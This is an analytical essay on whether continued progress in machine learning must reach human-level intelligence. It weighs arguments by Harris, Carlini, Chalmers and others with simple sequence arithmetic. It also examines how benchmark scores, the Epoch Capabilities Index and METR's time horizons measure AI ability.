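# Must steady progress in machine learning reach human-level intelligence?

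## What do the two sides claim?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs in which an algorithm, rather than a programmer, determines the details of how the program works. Engineers choose a general form for the program, with a very large number of adjustable values, and supply examples. The algorithm then changes the values little by little until the program's outputs fit the examples. Speech recognition, automatic translation and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are all made this way. To compare a new system with an old one, researchers run both on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks also include a human score, so charts of results over the years often show a machine line climbing towards a flat human line and sometimes crossing it.

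People look at such charts and draw opposite conclusions. Some accept the crossing claim: continued improvement must eventually bring machine learning to human level. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten reports the everyday version from acquaintances who had seen AI do large parts of their day jobs: "if this continues, I guess we get AGI one day". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle more or less any intellectual task.)

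Others hold the asymptote view, on which machine learning may keep improving without end and still never reach human level. An asymptote is a value that a curve gets ever closer to without passing. A different commenter on Astral Codex Ten compares AI to aircraft, which went from the Wright Flyer to the jumbo jet in about sixty years and then became roughly 30% more fuel-efficient over the next sixty. The commenter thinks it is far too early to say where AI's progress will flatten. It might be somewhere above human level, or it might be at a program that can write newspaper articles and not much more, which is a low bar by now. The commenter considers the asymptote view possible but does not predict it.

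### What counts as human level

Both claims need a definition of "human level", which can mean at least three things. In the weakest sense, a machine matches people at one task, such as playing chess as well as a strong player. In the middle sense, it matches them at most tasks, usually most of those that people are paid to do. In the strictest sense, which the dispute is mostly about, it can do every cognitive task that skilled people can do, at least as well as they do. If a system passed the middle test but never passed the strict one because it failed at a few tasks, each side would have some reason to say it had been right.

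The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, thinks the phrase "human-level intelligence" is close to useless. People once thought chess required a uniquely human ability, but programs came to beat everyone at it without being generally intelligent. The same happened with writing poetry and talking about history. Carlini thinks human ability can't be measured on a single scale, so he would rather ask whether a system can do specific useful tasks. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* suggests that the standard for human-level intelligence keeps rising because some problems reveal their full size only after people have solved parts of them. As machines succeeded at image recognition, essay writing and the bar exam, observers each time noticed more things that a person can do and the machine can't. This is a particular problem for the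 asymptote view, because if the standard rises whenever machines improve, they will seem never to reach it, whether or not their progress is levelling off, unless they are judged against a list of tasks fixed in advance.

### The argument that improvement is enough

In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris (2016) defends the crossing claim. His main worry is what very capable machines might do to us, but he first argues that such machines are coming. He asks his audience to picture two doors. Behind one, computer hardware and software permanently stop improving. The only causes he can think of are catastrophes on the scale of a full nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact. Behind the other, people keep improving their machines year after year and at some point build machines smarter than themselves.

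Anyone who doubts the conclusion, Harris says, must reject one of three assumptions.

He assumes that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. He considers this more than an assumption because machines already outdo people at many narrow jobs, and the brain proves that matter can produce general intelligence, by which he means flexible thinking across many domains. He concludes that if people keep building systems of atoms that behave more and more intelligently, they will eventually build general intelligence, "unless we are interrupted". He says this doesn't depend on exponential progress or on Moore's law (the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) continuing to hold, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

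Harris next assumes that we will keep improving intelligent machines, and he sees no way to stop. His reasons are that intelligence is our most valuable resource and that we want to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer, understand economies better and improve climate science.

The last assumption is that humans are not at or near the peak of intelligence. Harris places a chicken, ordinary people and the mathematician John von Neumann on a scale of intelligence, and thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the scale extends far beyond von Neumann. He calls this the crucial insight, though he uses it mainly to describe what happens after machines match humans, when they would move further up the scale. Whether the existence of higher levels means that machines can reach them is a separate question. He adds that speed alone would put machines ahead. Circuits run about a million times faster than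 neurons, so a machine no smarter than a university research team would do 20,000 years of the team's work in a week.

That calculation assumes a machine that already thinks as well as a researcher, so it is no evidence that one will exist. *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a reply to the talk on the blog Conscious Entities, also doubts the calculation because nobody has shown that human-style thinking speeds up in step with raw computation. Its main complaint, though, is that Harris never says what machines are getting better *at*. It splits "intelligence" into computation, inventiveness and agency (having desires, plans and intentions of one's own). Computers plainly keep improving at computation, but on this account agency has no degrees, and something either is an agent or is not. If that is right, "it keeps improving" makes no sense for at least one of the things people care about. Several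 readers commented that a machine which pursues goals has all the agency that matters in practice, and they seem to have the stronger argument when human level means a standard of performance.

Harris's two-door argument also has a gap. He says we will improve our technology "if we are at all able to", but then considers only disasters that might stop us trying. He does not ask whether machines could get better every year and still fall short of human intelligence, and the claim that steady progress must cross that level depends on the answer.

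### The argument that the science might be too hard

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) fill in part of what Harris leaves out. They describe four ways humanity might survive AI, two of which are plateaus. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers prevent AI systems from ever becoming extremely powerful. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research that would make them that powerful. They describe the technical plateau carefully but mostly argue against it.

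One thought in its favour, which they take from the philosopher David Chalmers, is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. Learning, reasoning, language and creativity may not add up to one magnitude, in which case better and better components need not produce a greater intelligence overall. Against the technical plateau they raise three challenges:

- **Self-improvement.** Once AI systems reach roughly human level, people can use them to improve AI, and each improvement then speeds up the next.
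- **Numbers.** Superintelligence may be unnecessary. Millions of merely human-level systems, in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons, could be dangerous enough.
- **The record so far.** Scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data or the computing power spent on it) have held up well, and larger models have also picked up new abilities along the way.

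Of these challenges, only the record so far bears on whether machine learning will reach human level. The arguments from self-improvement and from numbers both start with human-level systems, so neither is evidence against a ceiling below human level, where a ceiling is the lowest level that a system, a method or a whole field will never exceed. The record is evidence of a trend, which may not continue.

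Cappelen and colleagues also report how defenders of the technical plateau respond to the trend. Critics such as Gary Marcus hold that scaling up language models will not give them the ability to plan, so AGI needs a fundamentally new design. Others expect human-written data to run out and doubt that models can learn well from model-written text. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these objections may be more relevant to the next few decades than to their own time frame of a few thousand years.

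If the question is whether machines will ever reach human-level intelligence, that remark greatly weakens most objections to present-day AI, because people would have thousands of years to come up with a new design. But a claim about the next three thousand years is almost impossible to test, and it is of little use to a reader who wants to know about the next twenty.

A technical plateau also matches the asymptote view only loosely. "Extremely powerful" here means able to threaten humanity's survival, which is different from human-level. Cappelen and colleagues, replying to critics, say that if fairly weak AI drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years, that would not count as a technical plateau. So machines might stay below human level permanently even if no technical plateau occurred. The paper also has no estimate that could settle the matter. Its table lists probabilities for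 a technical plateau from 5% to 90%, but they belong to invented characters such as a "pessimist" and a "strong optimist". Cappelen and colleagues do reject the strong optimist's outlook, which assigns 90% to each of the four stories.

### Four outcomes that look alike

When somebody says that AI will "level off", they may have any of four things in mind.

Improvement that approaches an asymptote never stops, but the gains shrink so fast that their total stays below a fixed limit. This refutes the claim that steady progress must eventually cross human level, but only if the limit is no higher than that level.

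In a temporary plateau, improvement stops or nearly stops and later resumes. Carlini gives the example of vacuum tubes, the components of early computers. Physics ruled out packing a million of them into a square inch, but the transistor removed the need to. He saw something similar in AI. In late 2024 people were saying that language models had stalled at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. Within months, OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's r1 had surpassed that level with the help of reinforcement learning. For r1, this meant having a model attempt hard problems and training it towards the correct attempts.

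A slowdown is milder than an asymptote because progress continues, at a lower rate, with no upper limit. If a system needs fifty more points on some scale and its yearly gain drops from ten points to one, it gets there in fifty years instead of five. Harris's remark that speed doesn't matter is correct for this case. But a slowdown and an asymptote can look the same for a long time, and sixty years of small gains in the fuel efficiency of jets are consistent with either.

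Finally, people may decide to stop. Cappelen and colleagues consider three possible bans: on anything stronger than current systems (where the line would be fuzzy), on all machine learning, or on all artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages. A ban might be enforced through treaties like those on chemical weapons, taboos like the one on human cloning, or controls on the specialised chips that large models need. They see three obstacles: the world does not agree that AI threatens its existence, governments and companies have strong reasons to continue, and whoever stops alone lets rivals get ahead. A ban might still come about through public reflection, persuasion by AI systems themselves, or accidents bad enough to frighten everyone.

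Progress could also stop without a ban if money runs out. Carlini gives the example of NASA, whose share of the US federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. An observer in the mid-1960s could reasonably have expected bases on the Moon, but within five years the share had halved, and it never recovered. Cappelen and colleagues leave readers to decide whether a failure for lack of funds is technical or cultural. The difference matters a great deal here. If people stopped by choice or for lack of money, Harris would be wrong to assume that we will keep going, but we still wouldn't know whether machine learning could have reached human level if we had.

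### A ceiling on what?

Claims about a ceiling also differ in scope, and the narrowest concerns one method. Carlini thinks that transformers, the design behind today's language models, might have a hard limit "in the same way that SVMs did in the past". SVMs, or support vector machines, were a popular technique for sorting data into classes before deep neural networks displaced them. Carlini compares working under such a limit to trying to reach the Moon by building taller towers. A taller tower or a hot-air balloon gets closer, but getting there takes a rocket. He adds that the comparison is imperfect, because known physical laws explain why towers and balloons can't reach the Moon, and nobody has found such a law for language models.

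The claim that machine learning as a whole has a ceiling is much broader, because it has to cover every way of fitting a program to data, including ways that nobody has invented. The broadest claim is that all machines have a ceiling. Anyone defending it must deny Harris's premise about information processing or hold that the brain does something no machine could ever reproduce.

Harris makes the broadest claim, which is about machines of any kind. In his earlier essay, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), he writes that "we need only continue to produce better computers", and in the talk he speaks of systems of atoms. Neither argument depends on machine learning. Someone could accept all three of his premises and still think that human-level machines will come from some other technology, such as a detailed copy of a brain. Ben Chugg of the Increments podcast, quoted in The Deep Dish's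 *ai doom highlights*, says that Harris has since extended the argument to machine learning, reasoning that the brain is doing something, so neural nets must be able to do it too. Chugg traces this reasoning to a mathematical result that, for any given function, some neural network approximates it as closely as you like. Strictly, the result covers only well-behaved functions, and it doesn't show that training would find the right network.

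Carlini does not pick a side. In March 2025 he wrote that he would not be surprised if, within three to five years, language models did most or even all economically useful cognitive tasks better than human experts. He also would not be surprised if, after five years, they had only become better and cheaper in ordinary ways. He expected something in between and thought it a mistake to rule out either. He thought progress might be fast because the models had come so far in five years and might help to build their successors. He thought it might level off because of limits on data, computing power and money. The cost of the most expensive training run had risen from tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to tens of millions, and spending cannot keep multiplying like that indefinitely.

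He still suspected that something fundamental would get in the way of exponential growth, but admitted to having "no earthly idea" what it would be, and no evidence for it beyond the general experience that scaling anything up a great deal brings surprises. He was cautious because he had been wrong before. Around 2021 he had been confident that a model trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name, in advance, a specific thing that language models will never do. His forecast is also narrower than either claim, since it covers one method and about five years. If language models made no progress for five years, the crossing claim could still be true, because it sets no deadline.

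## Does endless improvement guarantee reaching human level?

Endless improvement does not guarantee reaching human level, because a quantity can rise forever without reaching a given level. Harris is therefore wrong to say that any progress at all is enough. This does not rule out the weaker claim that progress will probably reach human level.

The Marquis de Condorcet, in hiding during the French Revolution, predicted an "indefinite" increase in the average length of human life, and explained that the word could mean two things. The average might keep rising towards a limit that it never reaches, or it might eventually exceed any given length. He adds that if we know only that the increase never stops, we don't know which of these is happening. Comegna reprints the passage in *progress guaranteed*.

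### A rising sequence can stop short

Suppose a single number can measure a machine's ability, and write $a_n$ for that number after $n$ rounds of improvement. The machine gets better every round, so $a_1 < a_2 < a_3 < \cdots$. Suppose also that no term exceeds some number $B$. Then the sequence converges to a limit $L$, the smallest number that no term exceeds. Some term must exceed any given number below $L$, because otherwise that number would be a smaller bound. The sequence never falls, so all later terms stay between that number and $L$. No term equals $L$, because the next term would then be larger than $L$.

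This argument does not determine the value of $L$. If human level is $H$ and $L \leq H$, the machine improves at every step forever but never reaches $H$.

Suppose human level is 100 and three machines start at 50. The first gains 20 points, then 10, then 5, with each gain half the one before. The second gains 1 point at every step. The third gains $10/n$ points at step $n$, so it gains 10 points, then 5, then about 3.33, then 2.5.

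| Step | Halving gains | Gains of 1 | Gains of 10/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 51 | 60 |
| 3 | 85 | 53 | 68.3 |
| 10 | 89.96 | 60 | 79.3 |
| 31 | just under 90 | 81 | 90.3 |
| 50 | just under 90 | 100 | 95.0 |
| 83 | just under 90 | 133 | 100.02 |

The halving gains add up to 40, so that machine approaches 90 and never reaches the human level of 100. The machine with constant gains gets there in 50 steps. The gains of $10/n$ also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no upper limit, so that machine passes 100 at step 83. Steps 3 and 4 together add at least 5 points, as do steps 5 to 8, steps 9 to 16, and so on without end. The halving machine leads both others for the first thirty steps, so the scores at that stage would wrongly suggest that it is the most likely to reach human level.

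So we can't tell from shrinking gains alone whether a machine will reach human level. That depends on whether the sum of the gains is bounded and, if it is, whether the bound is large enough to cover the distance. If the halving machine had started with a gain of 30 instead of 20, its limit would have been 110, and it would have passed 100 on the third step. Even when the sum is unbounded, progress can be too slow to be useful. The $10/n$ machine will reach 150 eventually, but only at step 12,367.

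### Three meanings of "steady improvement"

People who say that machine learning improves steadily may mean that its performance always rises, rises by at least a fixed amount each time, or rises by a fixed percentage each time.

"Always rising" doesn't support the crossing claim. The halving machine is always rising.

Endless improvement does guarantee reaching human level if every step gains at least some fixed amount, however small. A machine that starts at $a_0$ and gains at least $d$ points per step reaches human level, $H$, in at most $(H - a_0)/d$ steps, rounded up. In the example, a minimum gain of 0.01 points per step gets the machine there within 5,000 steps.

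A fixed percentage gain is stronger still, because 1% of a growing total is a growing amount. From 50, gains of 1% per step reach 100 in 70 steps, and gains of 10% reach it in 8. But the percentage has to be of the machine's current level, and people often quote percentages of something else. Suppose a system answers 40% of questions wrongly, and each year's version makes a fifth fewer mistakes than the last. This is steady exponential progress in a sense, but the error rate only approaches zero. It falls below a human error rate of 5% in the tenth year. If skilled people make no mistakes on the test, the system never matches them. The halving machine improves in the same way, since every step removes half of its remaining distance to 90.

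The gains don't have to be a fixed amount or a fixed percentage, as the $10/n$ machine shows. But somebody who knows only that machine learning keeps improving can't conclude that it will reach human level without also knowing something about the size of the gains.

### Diminishing returns

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) used this arithmetic in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* to challenge the idea of a technological singularity, in which machines that can redesign themselves improve at a runaway pace. He wrote that most AI systems so far had shown diminishing returns, with easy early gains followed by great difficulty. An AI system might therefore improve itself infinitely many times while its total improvement stayed bounded. In his example, each generation improves by half as much as the last, so the system never more than doubles its intelligence.

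That is right if the first gain is half the starting level. On the scale above, the machine would go from 50 to 75, then to 87.5, then to 93.75, and would approach 100 without reaching it. But Walsh himself expected super-human AI in 30 or 40 years and doubted only the runaway growth, as Yampolskiy (2017) notes in *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to him.

Machines could not escape the bound just by improving faster and faster. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a machine that takes two years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The successor takes one year to produce the next version, which takes six months to produce the one after, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years if the laws of physics allowed it, which Chalmers says they don't. With gains of 10% every time, intelligence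 would pass any finite level within those four years. With the halving gains, it would still not pass 90, because producing generations faster doesn't change the sum of their gains.

Chalmers recognizes this weakness and considers the possibility that a 10% gain leads to only 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If that pattern continued forever, the machine would end up only about 21% above its starting level. To close a related gap, he suggests making each increase a fixed ratio and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. Gains of 10% would then lead from human level to superintelligence in 49 generations. He is discussing progress after machines reach human level, but the same arithmetic applies below it.

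"Diminishing returns" can also mean that each further gain requires more resources than the last, but this gives the asymptote view much less support. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. This is a reasonable objection to a runaway intelligence explosion. But linear gains don't shrink, so they eventually reach any level as long as hardware keeps improving exponentially.

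According to the summary, the number of transistors in the best circuits also rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, or 25 doublings. If each doubling added 2 points on the example's scale, a machine's score would have risen from 50 to 100 over those fifty years. If people then added only a constant number of transistors each year, the gains would shrink roughly as $10/n$ does, and the score would still eventually pass any level, though very slowly. The score would stay under a ceiling only if hardware stopped growing or approached a limit, or if the relation between hardware and performance stopped holding.

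A post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, gives another model with no explosion and no ceiling. If the growth rate of intelligence is proportional to its logarithm, then intelligence grows over time $T$ like $T \log T$, which is barely faster than a straight line but still passes every finite level.

### Possible is not the same as likely

The halving machine stops short of 90 only because the example gives it a first gain of 20. A different first gain would put the limit at 110 or at 10,000. The example proves that the asymptote view is coherent, meaning that there is no contradiction in improving for ever and never reaching human level. It gives no reason at all to think that machine learning behaves like this. (A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row without contradiction, and nobody should expect it to.)

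In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus answered Condorcet by distinguishing progress that has no limit from progress whose limit is unknown. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and small legs. Malthus argued that if they could always breed sheep with slightly smaller ones, the heads and legs would eventually dwindle to nothing, which is absurd, so there must be a limit. He couldn't say where it was, but he said the sheep would never have heads and legs as small as a rat's. Similarly, he argued that no gardener could claim to have seen the finest possible carnation, but no carnation would ever grow as big as a large cabbage.

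If Malthus is right, defenders of the asymptote view only need good grounds for putting the ceiling below human level, and don't have to say exactly where it is. Malthus had such grounds for the carnation, because he knew from experience that its stalk is too weak to hold up a flower the size of a cabbage. As Carlini admits, nobody has found a comparable law for language models.

The record of progress also gives some information about where a ceiling could be, because a machine that reaches a new level rules out every ceiling below it. Somebody who sees the machine at 50 and thinks its ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 should give the asymptote view a 50% chance. When the machine gets to 80, only the range from 80 to 150 is left, and the chance of a ceiling below 100 falls to 29%. At 90 it is 17%. The range is invented, and another scale would give a different result.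 Shrinking gains along the way would also count in favor of the asymptote view. But the person can't simply keep the estimate at 50% as the machine improves.

### The claim as a forecast

The claim that machine learning will reach human level is better made without the word "must". One can argue that machine learning has improved quickly for years, that the trend will probably continue, and that human level is not far ahead on it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues this way in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that if the exponential improvement continues, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He calls the continuation "not certain" but says a decade-long record supports it.

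Amodei assumes growth by a fixed percentage, so his conclusion follows if human level is a finite distance away on whatever scale is growing, but that condition is doubtful. The argument needs the extra premise that gains will not shrink so fast that progress levels off before reaching human level.

A qualification can easily hide this premise. Harris says machines will get there "unless we are interrupted", and Chalmers defends his own conclusion "absent defeaters". Chalmers limits defeaters to things such as disasters, a lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. He points out that the claim would be almost trivial if a defeater were anything that could prevent the outcome. Harris's phrase needs the same limit. If a technical ceiling counts as an interruption, his claim can't be false, even if machines never reach human level.

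How well a past trend supports the extra premise depends on how much further the trend has to go. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that people who don't understand what drives the trend default to Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, that gives AI's present trend roughly seven more years, with a 22% chance of less than two. According to the post, it is unclear what the probability distribution behind the 22% would mean for AI. Taken at face value, the same formula gives a 70% chance of at least three more years and a 26% chance of at least twenty. The trend is therefore decent support for the premise if human level is three years away at the current pace, but poor support if it is twenty years away. The formula can't show that AI must reach human level, however close that is, because it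 never gives a probability of 100%. A change in the trend also wouldn't necessarily mean that progress had reached a ceiling.

Astral Codex Ten places the burden of proof on anyone who says AI will never reach some particular level. They should offer a model of what drives progress or explain why Lindy's law is the wrong default. Princeton CITP places the burden on believers in an intelligence explosion. The two positions are compatible because machines could reach human level without an intelligence explosion.

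In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky takes a more practical approach to the burden of proof, treating it as a starting probability to update with further evidence. He describes a report that imagines a forecaster who knows only how long people have tried to build AGI, how much effort they have put in, and that they haven't succeeded. As of 2021, the report's best guesses for the chance of AGI were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. These are a useful baseline, but they deliberately leave out what AI systems can do, which is most of what has changed since.

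The report adapts the classic answer to an old puzzle. If the sun has risen on each of $N$ days and you know nothing else, the probability that it will rise tomorrow is $(N+1)/(N+2)$. For a field that has improved in each of 70 years without reaching human level, the formula gives a probability of 71/72, or about 99%, that it will improve next year, and the same probability that it will not reach human level next year. Both predictions can come true every year forever, which is what the asymptote view describes. Counting years therefore can't show which of the two positions is right. A forecaster also needs to know how much distance is left and how the gains are changing.

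The burden of proof should also grow with the strength of the claim. Anyone who says that machines must reach human level has to show that no limit will stop them short of it, and past progress can't show that. Someone who says only that machines will probably get there soon can cite recent progress as evidence. A critic of that forecast needs a reason to expect progress to stop before machines reach human level.

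## On what scale could machine ability have a ceiling?

The last section scored machines on an invented scale on which each point represented the same amount of ability. Nobody has such a scale for real systems. Researchers measure machine ability in several ways, and the same series of models can level off on one measure while climbing without limit on another. A claim that machine learning is levelling off therefore has no clear meaning without a specified measure.

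### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale shows which of two things has more of some quality, but not how much more. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the runner in second place may be a metre or a lap behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees adds as much temperature as going from 20 to 30. But its zero is only the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one amount can be twice another. Length, time and temperature in kelvin are ratio scales.

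The difference matters because we can replace the numbers on an ordinal scale with any others that keep the same order. Take the halving machine, whose score after $n$ steps is $90 - 40/2^n$. If its scale is only ordinal, we may relabel every score $a$ below 90 as $\log_2(40/(90-a))$. The old scores of 50, 70, 80 and 85 become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the same machine now gains exactly one point per step forever, with no asymptote.

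Relabelling the scores still can't bring the machine to human level. The new scale stretches the scores below 90 out to infinity, so it has no number for human level, which was 100 on the old scale. If a scale gives human level a finite number and a machine's score on it grows without limit, the machine must eventually pass human level. Anyone who points to a curve with no ceiling should therefore be able to say where human level is on it.

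### Percentage scores

A benchmark score measures the number of correct answers on a ratio scale, because sixty right answers are twice as many as thirty. It usually measures the ability behind those answers on an ordinal scale at best. Someone who gets six out of ten questions right on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

No score can exceed 100%, so any model that keeps improving on a fixed test must eventually improve more slowly, even if its ability has no ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that mistakes in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%, and that random guessing on four-option questions earns 25%. At the bottom of the range, OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is more capable.

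People nevertheless plot such scores over time and search the plots for speed-ups and inflection points. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this habit. An inflection point is where an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and begins to slow. Most benchmark curves have an inflection point somewhere in the middle, and it may reflect only the mix of easy and hard questions.

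### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Epoch AI, wanted a scale that would outlast any single test. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one equation to all of them:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores together. Because many models have been scored on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Epoch uses this method for its public Epoch Capabilities Index.

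Suppose $\alpha_b$ is 1 and a model gains one unit of capability every year, starting three units below the benchmark's difficulty. Its yearly scores will be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains in score shrink in the second half even though capability rises at a constant rate. The index removes this false ceiling, since $C_m$ can be any number. The index can still stall if test writers run out of hard questions, because perfect scores on every benchmark can't distinguish one sufficiently high capability from another.

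The index has no true zero. The equation gives the same scores if we add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiply them all by a constant and divide every $\alpha_b$ by it. In their paper, Ho and colleagues put the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the public index, Epoch fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations. Because the zero is arbitrary, the percentage by which GPT-5 exceeds Claude 3.5 Sonnet is meaningless. It is between a third and a half on the paper's scale, depending on the version of Sonnet, but 15% on the public one.

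Whether the index is at least an interval scale depends on the curve $\sigma$, which Ho and colleagues chose for convenience. With that curve, going from 88% to 95% on a test takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%. If scores instead rose in a straight line until they hit 100%, the first step would take less than a third of the gain needed for the second. Ho and colleagues also tried the straight line, and it accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for $\sigma$, so we can't tell from the data which intervals are the real ones.

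The choice between those two curves probably matters little for the overall trend, because many benchmarks overlap on each part of the scale. The method's assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch, is riskier. Science questions, video comprehension and programming have no obvious reason to relate to general capability in the same way. If newer, harder tests had differently shaped curves from older ones, steady progress could look like a surge or a slowdown. A gradual drift in shape is plausible, because test writers aim for questions that separate the models of the day. A defender of the index can answer that most benchmark curves look roughly S-shaped, and that departures from that shape may be too small to distort the overall trend. Simulated data with differently shaped curves would help to settle how large the departures must be to distort it.

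### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures ability by the length of tasks that a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software. In one of the shortest, the model has to pick out a particular type of file from four names, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the length $t$ of a task is an average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeeded. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this equation to the results:

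$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{agent}}(\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\big)$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives 50%, so $h$ is the system's 50% time horizon. The number $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Epoch equation with $\log h$ in place of capability and $\log t$ in place of difficulty, except that difficulty is based on measured time instead of the models' scores.

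Minutes have a true zero, so the horizon is a ratio scale for human working time. But it would be odd to treat it as a ratio scale, or even an interval scale, for ability. METR's estimates are 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If every extra minute stood for the same amount of ability, this upgrade would be a larger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings gives a more believable comparison. Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5, which is about 13 doublings above GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds.

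It also makes sense to count in doublings because long tasks are made up of shorter ones, as a book is made up of chapters and a chapter of sections. If each task contains three tasks from the level of complexity below, every level takes three times as long, and a machine that climbs the levels at a steady pace will have an exponentially growing horizon. The range of METR's tasks, from one second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings, has a similar effect. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, a model that completed another 6% of them would double its horizon, and steady gains in the percentage score would appear as exponential growth.

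Even doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises roughly linearly on that scale elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better than the standard method did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

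The length of a task also depends on whom researchers time. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own software. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for machines. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some puzzles in simple spatial reasoning or intuitive physics are quick for people but hard for AI, while other work would take people extremely long and AI hardly any time. It still treats METR's clear trend line as a sign that the horizon measures something real.

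Ho and colleagues found that the two scales are closely related. A horizon is roughly $\exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$, where $C$ is capability on the paper's scale, so one more unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. A straight line on the Epoch index and an exponential curve in METR's hours can therefore describe the same progress. But a conversion like this can't create or remove a ceiling, because if $C$ approaches a limit, so does the horizon.

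### Is there a true scale of ability?

These measures, and any future ones, may all lack intervals that correspond to ability itself. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* doubts that combining many tests would help by cancelling out their distortions, though the post allows that the usual tests may, by luck, divide the road to AGI into fairly even steps.

Chess ratings are an example of a successful scale of ability. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one anywhere on the scale. This works because being good at chess is more or less the same as winning chess games. A good programmer isn't just someone who answers programming questions correctly, so the odds of a correct answer don't convert into amounts of skill. The history of temperature offers some hope of finding a better scale. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree slightly between their fixed points, and physicists eventually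 found a scale that depends on neither liquid. But they had a theory of heat to guide them, and nobody has a comparable theory of ability.

One reply is that critics expect too much of the numbers, because a model with twice the horizon need not feel twice as good to use. Users may have to step in half as often, but each time they face about twice as much unfamiliar work and a more complicated failure. This explains why progress can feel slower than it looks on METR's chart, but it also means that doubling the horizon does not double usefulness. Another reply is that people can compare some gaps in ability without a proper scale. The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-5, for example, is plainly larger than the gap between two neighbouring versions of one model. Such judgements show that machines have improved greatly, but they are too coarse to show whether improvement is approaching a limit.

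### From error rates to task lengths

Some changes of scale, unlike the one that links the Epoch index to METR's hours, can remove a ceiling completely. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, a system gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task. The system then completes the task with probability $p^n$. Its 50% horizon, counted in steps, is the $n$ at which $p^n = 0.5$:

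$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Accuracy rises by 0.9 points between the first two rows and by 0.09 points between the last two, but the horizon grows tenfold each time. On a chart, accuracy would flatten towards 100% while the horizon grew without limit.

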